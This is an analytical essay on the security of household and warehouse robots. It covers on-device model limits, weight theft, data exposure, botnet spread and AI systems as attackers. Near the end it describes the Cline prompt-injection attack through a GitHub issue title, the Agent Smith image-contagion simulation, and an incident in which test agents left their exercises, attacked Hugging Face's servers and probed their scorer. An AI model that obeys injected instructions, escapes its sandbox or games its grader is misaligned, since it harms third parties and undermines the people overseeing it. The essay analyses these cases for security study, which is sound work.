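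Real speeds are lower than this limit, but the limit is still useful. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) calculates about 19 tokens a second for an 8-billion-parameter model on a phone with 77 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth, and reports that the best current phones run at about that speed. *Where Is VLA Inference Time Spent?* (2026) measured 9.6 milliseconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model on an H100, and 5.7 after further optimisation. Reading the weights alone would take 3.7 milliseconds. *Characterizing VLA Models* (2026) reports that Thor has five times the computing power of Orin but ran robot models only 1.4 times as fast. Thor's memory bandwidth is about 1.3 times that of the AGX Orin, so bandwidth explains the result much better than computing power does.

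*RUBATO* (2026) notes that the limit doesn't hold with speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large one checks them all in a single reading of its weights. Some models also use only part of their weights for each token, which makes $S$ smaller. But a rented data-centre chip can use both methods too, so they do little to make the arm more attractive.

Sixty-eight tokens a second is faster than anyone reads, and would be enough to hold a conversation with a victim. A full day's output would be 5.9 million tokens, which would save the intruder only about $1.20 at the 2024 price Erdil quotes for a model of this size, 20 cents per million. The intruder could generate more tokens by writing many texts at once, because one reading of the weights can serve all of them. But an H100 does everything in this calculation faster, and Erdil assumes that renting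 one costs $2 an hour, so even an arm running at full capacity would replace less than $48 of rented computing a day. The arm would probably also tidy the kitchen noticeably more slowly, since its own model needs the same memory.

Many robots have less memory. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) examined a G1 robot whose computer has 8 gigabytes. The robot's own software was using about 3 gigabytes when sampled, so a 4-gigabyte language model would only just fit. NVIDIA's T3000, a new module for mass-market robots, has 32 gigabytes, which is too little for the 70-billion-parameter model in the table.

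### Why a thousand devices do not make one large model

If one device can hold only a small model, an intruder with thousands of devices might try to split a large model between them. The simplest way is to give each device some of the model's layers. The first device does its part of the calculation and sends the result to the second, and so on, until the last device produces a token and the chain starts again. If the devices are alike, the time per token is roughly

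$$t \approx \frac{S}{B} + h\,d$$

where $S$ is now the weights that the whole chain reads, $B$ is the bandwidth of one device, $h$ is the number of hops from one device to the next, and $d$ is the network delay per hop. Adding devices doesn't reduce $S/B$, because they work one after another and only one of them is reading at any moment. It does increase $h$.

Suppose an intruder spreads a model's 400 gigabytes of weights over 100 vacuums, each with the bandwidth of an Orin Nano, and each hop between vacuums takes 30 milliseconds. Reading the weights takes 5.9 seconds and the hops take 3 seconds, so each token takes almost 9 seconds and a sentence of twenty tokens takes about three minutes. If the model needed only a tenth of its weights for each token, the reading would fall to 0.6 seconds, but the hops would still take 3 seconds. Another thousand vacuums would let the intruder run ten more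 copies of the model at the same speed.

Data centres avoid this by splitting each layer, so that all the chips read at once. The chips then have to combine their results before any of them can go on. In Erdil's model of a standard design, this happens four times per layer, or 320 times per token for a model with 80 layers. A message takes about a millionth of a second between neighbouring chips in a data centre, but it might take 20 milliseconds between homes. At that speed, the 320 waits would add 6.4 seconds to every token.

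*Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) tested the first method with Petals, a system that lets volunteers run large models together. Three servers running Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, produced 2.29 tokens a second on a fast network. Adding delay, so that a message and its reply took 100 milliseconds, reduced this to 1.57. Each token therefore took 0.2 seconds longer, as the formula predicts for four one-way trips of 50 milliseconds, from the user to the first server, on to the second and third, and back. With twelve servers and a larger model, the same delay added 0.95 seconds, somewhat more than the formula predicts. Cutting the network's capacity to a tenth made almost no difference in either case, because the servers exchange only a few kilobytes per token. A home internet connection with more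 capacity would therefore not help the intruder unless it also had a shorter delay.

The team also ran BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on 14 real servers in Europe and North America, where it produced 0.83 tokens a second. Volunteers had provided those servers, which had graphics cards far more powerful than anything in a vacuum cleaner. Captured devices would be slower, and their owners would switch them off without warning. In a smaller test, Borzunov and colleagues made one message in a hundred fail. A system that restarted the whole text after each failure dropped from 17.1 tokens a second to 0.18. Their own method, which replaces only the failed server, dropped from 11.4 to 3.38. So an intruder could keep a pool of unreliable devices running, but the model would run much more slowly.

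Work is easy to split among devices when none has to wait for another. The same 14 servers could process 179 tokens a second when reading 64 existing texts at once instead of writing one new text. An intruder could also put a complete small model on every device and have each write to a different victim. A thousand Orin Nanos could then produce up to 17,000 tokens a second in total, although each text would be no better than a small model can write. About twenty H100s, each writing one text, could match that total for about $40 an hour. Sending junk traffic and trying stolen passwords are just as easy to split, and neither needs an AI model.

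### Copying the weights

Whoever controls a device has access to the model on it. The survey *Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to copy a model from a phone. An attacker can take the model file from storage, read the weights from memory while the model runs, or work them out from side channels, which are indirect traces of a computation, such as its timing. Encrypting the file blocks only the first method, because ordinary processors need unencrypted weights to run the model.

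In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) measured how well app makers protect their models. They collected 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and searched them for AI software and model files. To tell whether a file was encrypted, they measured how random its contents looked, since a well-encrypted file looks almost the same as random data. They found 1,468 apps with a model on the phone, and 602 of these (41%) did not encrypt it.

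For encrypted models, the team ran the apps on a phone and searched its memory for the decrypted weights, deliberately using simple methods. They report success with 66% of the protected apps, but this can't mean 66% of all the protected apps they found, because the 18 different models they extracted appeared in 347 apps, or 43% of that total. The reuse of models may matter more than the success rate. Many app makers buy face recognition or card reading from the same few suppliers, so someone who copies a model from one app may have the model from dozens of others. *NeuroDeX* (2025) reports that a later tool, DeMistify, could extract and run 82.73% of the models its makers tried.

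These were mostly small, specialised models in phone apps, and the numbers don't show how well robot makers protect theirs. But robot makers have the same difficulty hiding a model on a machine that somebody else owns. *FlexServe* (2026) points out that operating systems are large and full of bugs, and that an intruder who controls the system's core can take a language model's weights while it is running.

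Copying the weights is worthwhile when they are secret and were expensive to produce. Sun and colleagues estimate that a thief could save up to millions of dollars in licence fees and development. *TZ-LLM* (2025) gives a similar figure for the cost of developing such a model, and adds that a leak could destroy the developer's lead over competitors. If the kitchen arm's base model is public, only the results of the maker's further training are secret, but a rival company with a similar arm might still want them, as might someone who wants to compute adversarial patches.

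None of this requires capturing a stranger's arm. Sun and colleagues assumed a thief who installs the app on their own phone, and a thief who wants the arm's model can likewise buy an arm and take as long as they need. Breaking into someone else's kitchen for the weights would be pointless unless the maker sells only to selected customers. A second arm with the same model would give the thief no new weights.

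### Stealing paid access to a better model

Someone who wants to use a capable model for free can more easily steal access to one in the cloud than take the arm's weights or computer. Companies pay cloud providers for access to the strongest models, and their programs authenticate with a secret key. A thief who finds the key can send requests at the company's expense. In 2024 Sysdig, a cloud security company, described such thefts, which it called "LLMjacking", and estimated that they could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day.

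A company's stolen key gives the thief the use of a much larger model than any robot could hold, running at data-centre speed. The thief doesn't get the weights, and loses access when the company notices the bill and cancels the key. But they can look for another key, which is presumably less work than taking over robots one by one. The login for a kitchen arm's cloud planner may be worth less than a company's key, because a careful maker would limit the spending and the types of request allowed on each arm's login.

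### What the device sees and records

The arm's data is harder to get elsewhere, because nobody can download a view of a particular kitchen, the conversations in it or the letters on the worktop. The most detailed public account of what a robot collects and sends out is Mayoral-Vilches's assessment of Unitree's G1 humanoid, published in September 2025. A shorter version is in *Cybersecurity AI*, by Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025).

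The G1 opened connections to two servers within five seconds of starting, and reopened them if they broke. The connections were encrypted, so for ten minutes on 9 September 2025 Mayoral-Vilches captured the messages inside the robot, just before encryption. Every 300 seconds the robot sent a report of about 4.6 kilobytes with the state of its battery, its orientation, the position and temperature of each joint, the programs it was running, and how much of its processor and memory they used. He found no notice to the owner about these reports and no way to turn them off.

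That is a report on the machine's condition, which a maker could use for maintenance. It is less clear whether the G1 also sends sound and pictures. The robot records both, and its software includes a component for streaming video to Amazon's cloud. In the full assessment, Mayoral-Vilches says the connections transmit audio and visual data. But in the shorter version, he and his co-authors say their limited inspection couldn't confirm that these recordings leave the robot. Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* nonetheless reported that the captured samples showed the robot sending them. *Hacking Embodied AI* (2026), from Recorded Future, a company that sells threat intelligence, says the data potentially included audio and video, but omits "potentially" in a caption.

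The amount of data suggests that the two connections did not carry video. Mayoral-Vilches gives a rate of 1.03 megabits a second to the main server, which would be enough for a modest video stream. But he also gives a total of 187,378 bytes for the ten minutes, or about 2.5 kilobits a second, which is some 400 times less. The two figures can't both describe the same ten minutes. The total fits the small reports better, although it is still larger than a few of them would explain. A rate of 2.5 kilobits a second is far too low for video and too low for an ordinary voice call. A third connection, used by the robot's chat program, could have carried speech, but he did not publish a measurement of it.

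An intruder can take data that the maker chooses not to collect. On the G1, programs pass sound, video and three-dimensional scans of the room to one another without encryption, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that anyone on the same local network could intercept them. An intruder with root access to the kitchen arm could take the camera images directly. A language model with vision could then cheaply search hours of ordinary kitchen footage for anything valuable.

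### A position inside the network

Home routers normally block connections that start from outside. A captured arm is already inside the network, so it can contact the printer, the family's file storage and the other devices directly. It may also hold passwords or certificates that the maker's servers accept.

To see what an attacker could do from this position, Mayoral-Vilches installed an AI agent, a language model with tools for testing computer security, on a G1 he already had access to and gave it Unitree's servers as a target. The agent listed the robot's connections and found a private key that any program on the robot could read, as well as a program that did not check the identity of the server it was talking to. It then tried to connect without a login to the server that receives the robot's reports, but the server refused the connection. An attempt to reach the chat server also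 failed.

The key might have got the agent further, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say that they prepared logins with the robot's certificates and held them back for ethical reasons. The agent listed possible attacks, such as interfering with software updates, but carried out none of them. Mayoral-Vilches also describes how an agent could spread to other devices on the network or hide stolen data in the robot's reports, but he doesn't report that the agent broke into any other machine.

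So the experiment shows that a robot can contain useful credentials and that an agent placed there can find them, but not that those credentials would have given access to Unitree's servers. The agent was separate software that the researchers brought with them, and nobody re-tasked the robot's own AI. The researchers don't say where the agent's language model ran. The robot has 8 gigabytes of memory, so the model may well have run on a server elsewhere, in which case the robot contributed only its files and network connection.

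Mayoral-Vilches's security company, Alias Robotics, developed the agent. He concludes that only security AIs can defend against such attacks, which is also an argument for the company's product. A failed login and a list of plans are weak evidence for that conclusion. The company's interest is little reason to doubt the individual findings, which other people with a G1 can check. He also gave the G1's security an overall grade of B+, so he was not uniformly hostile to Unitree.

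### The body

A hacked laptop can reveal its files and whatever is in front of its camera. A hacked robot arm can also open the drawer, take out an envelope and turn it towards the camera. It can affect things that have no network connection, such as a gas tap, a medicine bottle or a person's hand. The owner can restore deleted files from a backup but can't undo an injury that way.

Many household devices also grant access to anyone who is physically present. Some routers let a new device join when somebody presses a button on the case, on the assumption that only people in the house can reach it. An attacker who controls a robot arm within reach of the button can press it from elsewhere, and one who controls a mobile robot that can work a lock can open a door from the inside.

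There are few known cases of intruders using robots in this way. In the real case that Recorded Future cites, which is milder, somebody took over Ecovacs vacuums and used them to shout obscenities and racial slurs. It also describes a hypothetical scenario in which intruders send humanoid robots into a restricted area of a munitions factory.

A robotic body is also awkward to use from a distance. The kitchen arm can't leave the worktop, it may fail at unfamiliar tasks, and anyone in the room can see it move. An intruder can leave the camera running unattended, but the gripper is useful only when something worth moving is within reach. The arm is therefore rarely worth the effort for a criminal who wants money from as many households as possible. It is more useful to someone who wants to harm or rob a particular person, because they would otherwise have to go to the kitchen to move anything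 there.

For an intruder who has captured an ordinary household arm with a publicly available base model, a reasonable ranking would be:

| Rank | Asset | Easier source elsewhere | What a second captured arm adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data | None for this household, unless another device there is easier to enter | Another household's secrets |
| 2 | Network position | Any other poorly protected device in the home | Another private network |
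| 3 | Body | None, short of going to the kitchen | Another place to act |
| 4 | Computer | Rented data-centre chips | A little more computing, for work that divides well |
| 5 | Model | A free download, or an arm from a shop | Nothing |

The order reflects a judgement about how useful each item is to the intruder. A ranking by possible harm to the owner would put the body first. Data here includes stored logins, and a login for an expensive cloud planner could be the most valuable thing on a robot arm whose camera sees only a worktop.

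## How a takeover spreads from one device to many

An intruder who captures a second arm gains another household's secrets and access to another private network. How many arms the intruder captures depends on how the takeover spreads. It can spread in three main ways. A captured device can use a shared flaw to attack other devices within reach. An intruder can misuse something all the devices depend on, such as a common key, the maker's cloud or the server that sends out updates. Or the model in one device can send a message that misleads the model in the next, which then passes it on.

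### When an outbreak grows

If each captured device helps to capture others, the takeover behaves much like an infectious disease. The number to watch is how many further devices each captured one takes over before somebody repairs it:

$$R = c \times s \times d$$

Here $c$ is the number of vulnerable devices that a captured one contacts each day, $s$ is the chance that a contact succeeds, and $d$ is the number of days until repair. The outbreak grows if $R$ is more than 1 and dies out if it is less. The numbers in this table are invented to show how the formula works.

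| Setting | Contacts per day | Chance of success | Days until repair | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots moving around a warehouse | 12 | 5% | 10 | 6 |
| The same warehouse with a faster fix | 12 | 5% | 1 | 0.6 |
| Robots scattered among homes | 0.02 | 5% | 60 | 0.06 |

In the first warehouse, one captured robot leads to six more, and those lead to 36, until few vulnerable robots remain. With the faster fix, an outbreak averages $1/(1-R)$, or 2.5 robots, including the first. The threshold between these outcomes is a repair time of $1/(cs)$, about 1.7 days. For the homes it is 1,000 days, so a slow fix would hardly affect the spread, although it would matter a great deal to the owner of a captured robot.

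A fix also protects robots that the intruder has not reached. If the operator has fixed a share $v$ of the robots, $R$ falls to $R(1-v)$. An outbreak that would start at $R = 6$ can't grow once the operator has fixed more than five robots in six, so the operator can stop the spread without finding every robot.

The formula can overestimate spread when devices keep meeting the same neighbours. Suppose the kitchen arm is within Bluetooth range of only one other arm, in the flat next door, and tries to attack it once a day for 60 days. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the kitchen arm has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The formula gives $R = 3$, even though there is only one arm to capture. To spread further, the takeover also needs a captured device that can run the intruder's program. An intruder who can only steer a robot's legs cannot make it attack the next one.

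TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* lists similar reasons why an attack using UniPwn, a flaw in Unitree robots that its finders called wormable, might not spread far. Distance and separate networks limit how many other robots an infected one can reach, differences in settings and firmware make each attempt less likely to succeed, and prompt updates mean robots are repaired sooner. TechRadar considers a robot-to-robot outbreak unlikely, but it gives no figures for these effects, and an outbreak could start much more easily in a warehouse full of identical robots than on a street of houses.

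### Why a shared cloud is different

The formula assumes that new captures come from earlier ones. This isn't true of a cloud flaw like those that exposed the DJI and Shark vacuums, because the intruder can reach every device through the maker's servers without using one to capture another. Every device that is online and accepts the intruder's commands is at risk. The distance between homes, which kept $R$ at 0.06 in the example, offers no protection.

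*Skynet Starter Kit*, the summary of a talk by Qu, Xu and Xiao at a hacker congress in Hamburg, describes a flaw in Unitree's cloud management service that let them take over any of the company's G1 humanoid robots connected to the internet. The three work for Darknavy, a security company based in Singapore and Shanghai. According to *39C3*, heise's report on the talk, they put sales of the G1 at over 50,000, though many of those robots may have been offline at any given time.

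If a worm is spreading among robots, repairing each one a few days sooner can turn a growing outbreak into a shrinking one. A fast repair may help less with a cloud flaw, because an intruder with a prepared program might reach all the devices before anyone notices. When the maker fixes its servers, it closes that route but doesn't remove software the intruder has already installed on the devices.

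Once someone has extracted a key shared by all the robots, $s$ is close to 1 for every robot. But if the key works only over Bluetooth, the attacker or a captured robot still has to come within range of each additional robot.

### What criminals have done with millions of devices

The largest real outbreaks have involved cameras, routers and television boxes. A botnet is a group of compromised devices under one controller. Mirai, which appeared in 2016, was the model for many later botnets. Each infected device searched the internet for others and tried a list of factory-set passwords on them. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) puts its peak at about 600,000 devices. Mirai's operators used them for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many devices send a target so much traffic that it stops working.

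Mirai could grow so large because an infected camera could contact devices anywhere in the world, whereas a robot attacking over Bluetooth can contact only those nearby. Restarting a device cleared Mirai from its memory, but the device could soon be reinfected if the owner had not changed the password. The formula therefore counts a device as repaired only when the malware has been removed and the flaw has been fixed.

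Mirai's creators released its code, and criminals still build botnets from it. *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet 'Evooo1Bot' Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) reports one such botnet from August 2026. In March 2026, the United States, Canada and Germany had acted against four much larger botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, which together had infected more than three million devices. *DoJ Disrupts 3 Million-Device IoT Botnets Behind Record 31.4 Tbps Global DDoS* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that court documents describe all four as variants of Mirai.

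The Mirai botnet mostly found devices that were visible from the internet, but the Kimwolf botnet reached devices behind home routers through residential proxy services, which rent out home internet connections. Software on a television box, for example, forwards a proxy customer's traffic so that it appears to come from the household's address. If that software also lets the customer contact other devices in the house, it bypasses the router's protection. Kimwolf took over more than two million Android devices, most of them televisions and television boxes from little-known brands.

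A cheap television box in the next room could therefore give a stranger access to any open service on the kitchen arm. On 2 January 2026, the security firm Synthient disclosed the weakness that Kimwolf used to spread. Krebs on Security's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026) reports that the disclosure slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but that other botnets copied its method and competed for the same devices.

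The operators used the four botnets for hundreds of thousands of DDoS attacks, sometimes demanding money from the victims, and sold access to other criminals. The biggest attack, in November 2025, reached 31.4 terabits a second and lasted 35 seconds. Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* (2026) attributes it to Aisuru and estimates that Aisuru and Kimwolf control between one and four million devices. If two million took part, each had to send only about 16 megabits a second. An ordinary home connection can often carry that, and sending it takes very little computing power.

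In the biggest case of late 2026, the malicious software came installed on the devices, so it did not have to spread between them. Google announced in November that it had disrupted XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android television boxes. Google attributes the botnet with high confidence to Videostrong, the Chinese company that made many of the boxes. According to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (2026), the backdoor was in the firmware. New boxes were therefore already compromised when people bought them, and the botnet grew with sales.

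Videostrong sold access to the boxes to criminals, who used them to generate fake ad views, rent out the owners' internet connections, copy account details and install more malware. The criminals could also take screenshots and enter keystrokes. XCPE was hard to remove because its main component reinstalled itself from a protected part of the storage after a restart. Google expected closing the criminals' servers to cut off at least 10 million more devices, which other malware had infected by other routes.

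The criminals in these accounts wanted internet connections, home IP addresses and account details. None of the accounts describes them using an AI model on a captured device. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) comes closest, listing mass copying of web content for AI projects among the uses of residential proxies. The lack of such cases is consistent with a household device's model being of little use to an intruder, but it is not strong evidence about robots, because most of these devices probably had no general model to misuse.

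### The two robots in Shanghai

There is much less evidence of robots compromising other robots. The best-known demonstration took place in late 2025 at Geekcon, a security event in Shanghai. Darknavy's researchers reportedly took over an internet-connected humanoid by speaking to it, then used it to compromise a second robot that was offline. A hacked robot then knocked over a mannequin on command.

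Press accounts disagree about the link between the two robots. Fanatical Futurist (2025) names near-field communication (NFC), the technology in contactless bank cards, and says the second takeover took less than three minutes. Libero's *I robot AI possono essere hackerati e attaccare l'uomo, che succede?* suggests Bluetooth or Wi-Fi, and the report quoted in Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands* mentions only short-range wireless communication. The difference would matter in a warehouse, because NFC works only over a few centimetres, so robots would have to almost touch, while Bluetooth can reach across a room.

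The Slashdot report credits Yicai, a Chinese business news service. But *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025), a Yicai article of 17 December, describes two separate takeovers and no spread from one robot to another. Darknavy's team gained control of a four-legged Deep Robotics robot in an hour, and Qu took control of a Unitree humanoid in about a minute. The humanoid stopped responding to its controller, then rushed at Yicai's reporter, swinging its fist.

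In their own summary, Qu and colleagues report that one spoken or typed sentence got the AI agent on a Unitree humanoid to run commands with root access. According to heise, the G1 uses a ChatGPT model to turn speech into actions. Misleading a model usually gives an attacker influence over what the robot does next, but here it gave them control of the whole computer, because the software around the model let it run system commands as root. A password would not have prevented this, but limiting the commands the model could run probably would have.

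The summary doesn't mention one robot infecting another, and heise describes a botnet of thousands of robots only as a theoretical possibility. The team did find weaknesses in the G1's Bluetooth, local Wi-Fi and LoRa, the radio link used by its handheld controller. The LoRa link had no encryption, and its authentication relied on a two-byte value, which has only 65,536 possibilities. Unitree told the team that it could fix this only in the next generation of hardware, so existing robots may stay vulnerable for the rest of their working lives. As heise describes it, though, the LoRa flaw lets an attacker control a robot remotely but not run programs on it, so it would not be enough for a worm.

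If the press accounts of the second robot are right, only the first robot was taken over through its model, and the takeover then spread over a radio link. Like Laflamme's test of UniBLEed, such a demonstration shows that $s$ can be above zero but doesn't give a value for $c$ or $d$.

### Messages that models pass on

An attack could also spread entirely through messages between models. The first model receives a malicious message, follows its instructions, and includes it in what it sends to the next. *Agent Smith* (Gu et al., 2024) developed this idea in a simulation of up to a million AI agents talking in pairs. Each agent used LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, and kept a small album of images.

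In every round, half of the agents asked questions and the other half answered. An agent asking a question chose an image from its album and sent it along, and its partner stored the image. The researchers computed small changes to one image so that an agent holding it would tend to choose it again and would also produce harmful output. They put the image in a single agent's album. If $p$ is the share of agents that are infected, the spread follows

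$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{\beta\, p\,(1-p)}{2} - \gamma p$$

Here $\beta$ is the chance that an infected questioner infects a healthy partner, and $\gamma$ is the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round. The factor $1-p$ is there because only healthy partners can become infected, and the 2 is there because an infected agent asks the questions only half the time.

When $p$ is small, the infection grows if $\beta > 2\gamma$, which is the same condition as $R > 1$. An infected agent has on average half a suitable contact per round, each contact succeeds with probability $\beta$, and the infection lasts $1/\gamma$ rounds, so $R = \beta/(2\gamma)$. Above the threshold, the infected share settles at $1 - 2\gamma/\beta$. With invented values of $\beta = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, that would be 75% of the agents. If every contact succeeded and no agent recovered, the equation predicts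 that the infection would spread from one agent in a million to half a million in about 28 rounds.

Two features of the simulation made it easier for the takeover to spread than it might be among robots. The agents forwarded the image itself, so it reached each new agent unchanged, whereas a model that summarises a written message may drop the instruction. All the agents also used the same model, and the researchers had computed the image for that model. Robots from different makers probably won't share a model, though those from one maker may well do so.

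How robots communicate also affects whether a takeover can spread. If warehouse robots exchange only positions, battery levels and task numbers, their messages cannot carry a written order. If they send each other notes in ordinary language, one robot could report a blocked aisle and add an instruction it read on a label. The others would need to treat the note as information and not as an order, which is the same difficulty the kitchen arm has with the visitor's card.

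Liu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of spread: between individual robots, through a shared memory, and across a whole fleet. If all the robots consult the same notes, as they might consult a cloud service, one malicious note can reach every robot without any of them passing it on. Deleting the note stops further robots from reading it.

Their survey also lists trust between agents among the least-studied areas. They recommend that designers assume by default that some robots in a group may send false messages. There seems to be no public test in which a self-spreading message passed through a group of real robots. The million agents in *Agent Smith* are therefore evidence that the mechanism can work in software, but not that a robot fleet would behave the same way.

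Large groups of agents that read each other's messages exist outside simulations. Krebs on Security (2026) describes Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents that had over 1.5 million registered agents and more than 100,000 messages within a week. A forum is a kind of shared memory, so one post could reach many agents. Many of the agents on Moltbook had access to people's computers and accounts, but few if any had a body.

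### One issue title and thousands of computers

In January 2026 somebody used a single message to an AI model to get software onto thousands of real computers. The target was Cline, an AI coding assistant. Krebs on Security gives an account of the attack by the security firm grith.ai, in which the important steps were:

1. Cline's developers had set up an AI model, Claude, to sort the problem reports, or "issues", that people filed on the code-hosting site GitHub. Anyone with an account there could file one, and doing so started the model.
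2. On 28 January an attacker filed an issue whose title looked like a complaint about performance but contained an instruction to install a package. The system did not check whether the title might be hostile.
3. The attacker then exploited several other flaws to get a malicious package into Cline's next nightly release, which went out as an official update.
4. The update installed OpenClaw, an AI agent that can operate a computer on its own, with full access to the system and without the owners' consent.

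The message misled only one model, and the attack also relied on ordinary software flaws to get from that model to the release. The update system then delivered the result to everyone who installed the new version. This was therefore an attack through a shared server, and the formula for $R$ does not apply. None of the computers was a robot, but the attack happened to real users, so it is better evidence of the danger than a simulation of a million agents.

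The maker of the kitchen arm could have the same weakness without putting any AI in the arm. Suppose the maker uses a model to sort customers' complaints, and that model can also change the software that goes into the next update. A stranger could then try to reach every arm by writing a complaint that gets the model to add malicious code. If nobody noticed the code before the release, every arm would accept the update because the maker's own system had signed it.

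## When the attacker is itself an AI system

In the attack on Cline, a person chose the target and planned the steps. An AI system might do that work too. Suppose a large model in a data centre took over the kitchen arm and then the arms in other homes, with nobody directing it. Four things would have to be true:

1. The system can find flaws in devices and use them.
2. It can keep running, or at least keep giving orders, outside the computers its developer controls.
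3. It has a reason to want devices.
4. It can operate a body that is new to it.

Some takeovers require less of the attacking AI system. It does not have to move the device's arm if it only collects camera images, and it does not need its own reason to attack if a criminal tells it to take over robot vacuums.

News reports often use the same words for three situations, although the evidence for each is very different. A person may use an AI system as a tool for an attack. An AI system may exceed a legitimate task, for example by breaking into a computer to finish its work. Or an AI system may try to take over devices for goals that nobody gave it.

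### Simulated attacks on company networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes some of the most detailed measurements of the ability to find and use flaws. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. Its December results are in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and the earlier ones are in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

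| Range | What it simulates | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system, reached through office computers | Claude Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | A well-defended company network with no deliberate way in | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 completed runs, GPT-5.6 Sol none |

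In Zero Energy, the models started with a computer on the network, no login and the sole objective of gaining administrator control of the research systems. They worked out the rest by testing hypotheses and building or repairing their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median run for GPT-6.2 Astra as 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, which is presumably its fastest run.

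Several things made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and an important Windows protection, and no security staff were watching. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a set-up mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. AISI still describes the results as a minimum, because bigger budgets, better tools or human guidance could improve them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the range, thinks it is possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own. This is an informed judgement about ordinary networks, which AISI did not test.

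AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, which would be about a sixfold increase in a year ($2^{12/4.7} \approx 5.9$). Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then considerably exceeded that trend. The estimate is uncertain for the longest tasks, because only six take an expert eight hours or more.

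A second set of tests supports the same conclusion. The security firm Irregular, which worked with OpenAI, tests models on challenges built on real systems. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### From company networks to kitchens

None of AISI's three ranges contains a robot or a household appliance. Cooling Tower comes closest, because the goal is to interfere with industrial equipment. The Decoder reported that in early, failed attempts, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview got stuck on the office computers that came first, not on the control system. A newer version of Mythos Preview later completed the whole range. The unfamiliar industrial equipment was apparently not the main obstacle, though results from one simulated plant are weak evidence about robots in general.

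Many devices should be easier targets than Zero Energy. The Go2 robot dog accepted programs from any computer on its network without a login, so an attacker did not need 15 hours of original research to get in. Other devices would be particularly hard for an AI system because it cannot exploit a robot's Bluetooth flaw unless it already controls something nearby, and it cannot open a vacuum to extract a certificate, as tokay0 did. But much of the work involves only software, and a coding assistant already helped Azdoufal with it on the DJI Romo. Mayoral-Vilches tested an AI agent on a G1 humanoid in 2025, but there appears to be no public test of the newest models against a range of commercial robots.

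An AI attacker would change the cost of an attack more for some devices than for others. The cost per captured device is roughly

$$\text{cost} = \frac{F}{n} + m$$

where $F$ is the cost of finding a flaw, $n$ is the number of devices that share it, and $m$ is the cost of using it once. If finding a flaw cost $168, as a Zero Energy run did, and only one arm had it, the attacker would pay at least $168 for that arm. If all of the roughly 674,000 Shark vacuums that responded to tokay0's survey shared it, the search would cost about a fortieth of a cent per vacuum.

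With so many identical devices, the cost of finding the flaw hardly matters, and an ordinary program can do the repetitive work. AI could make a bigger difference where every device or home network is slightly different. A human intruder has to spend time on each one, so $m$ is large and most homes are not worth attacking. An AI system that works unattended could make those homes worth attacking.

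### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI was using exercises called ExploitGym to test how well the agents, which ran on its models, could break into software. Each agent had to exploit a specified flaw in a program and bring back a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof. The tests were meant to run in isolation, with some safeguards switched off to show the models' full ability.

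Some exercises were unintentionally unsolvable. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and these made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed with one another. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

OpenAI let outside researchers examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

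Accounts differ on what the agents were looking for. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers to the exercises. Wijk and colleagues concluded a month later that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand the program that scored them. The agents could already produce the flags by a shortcut, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. It did not, so the intrusion could not have improved their results. OpenAI reported both motives, describing some agents that searched for solutions and others that kept attacking although they already had the flag.

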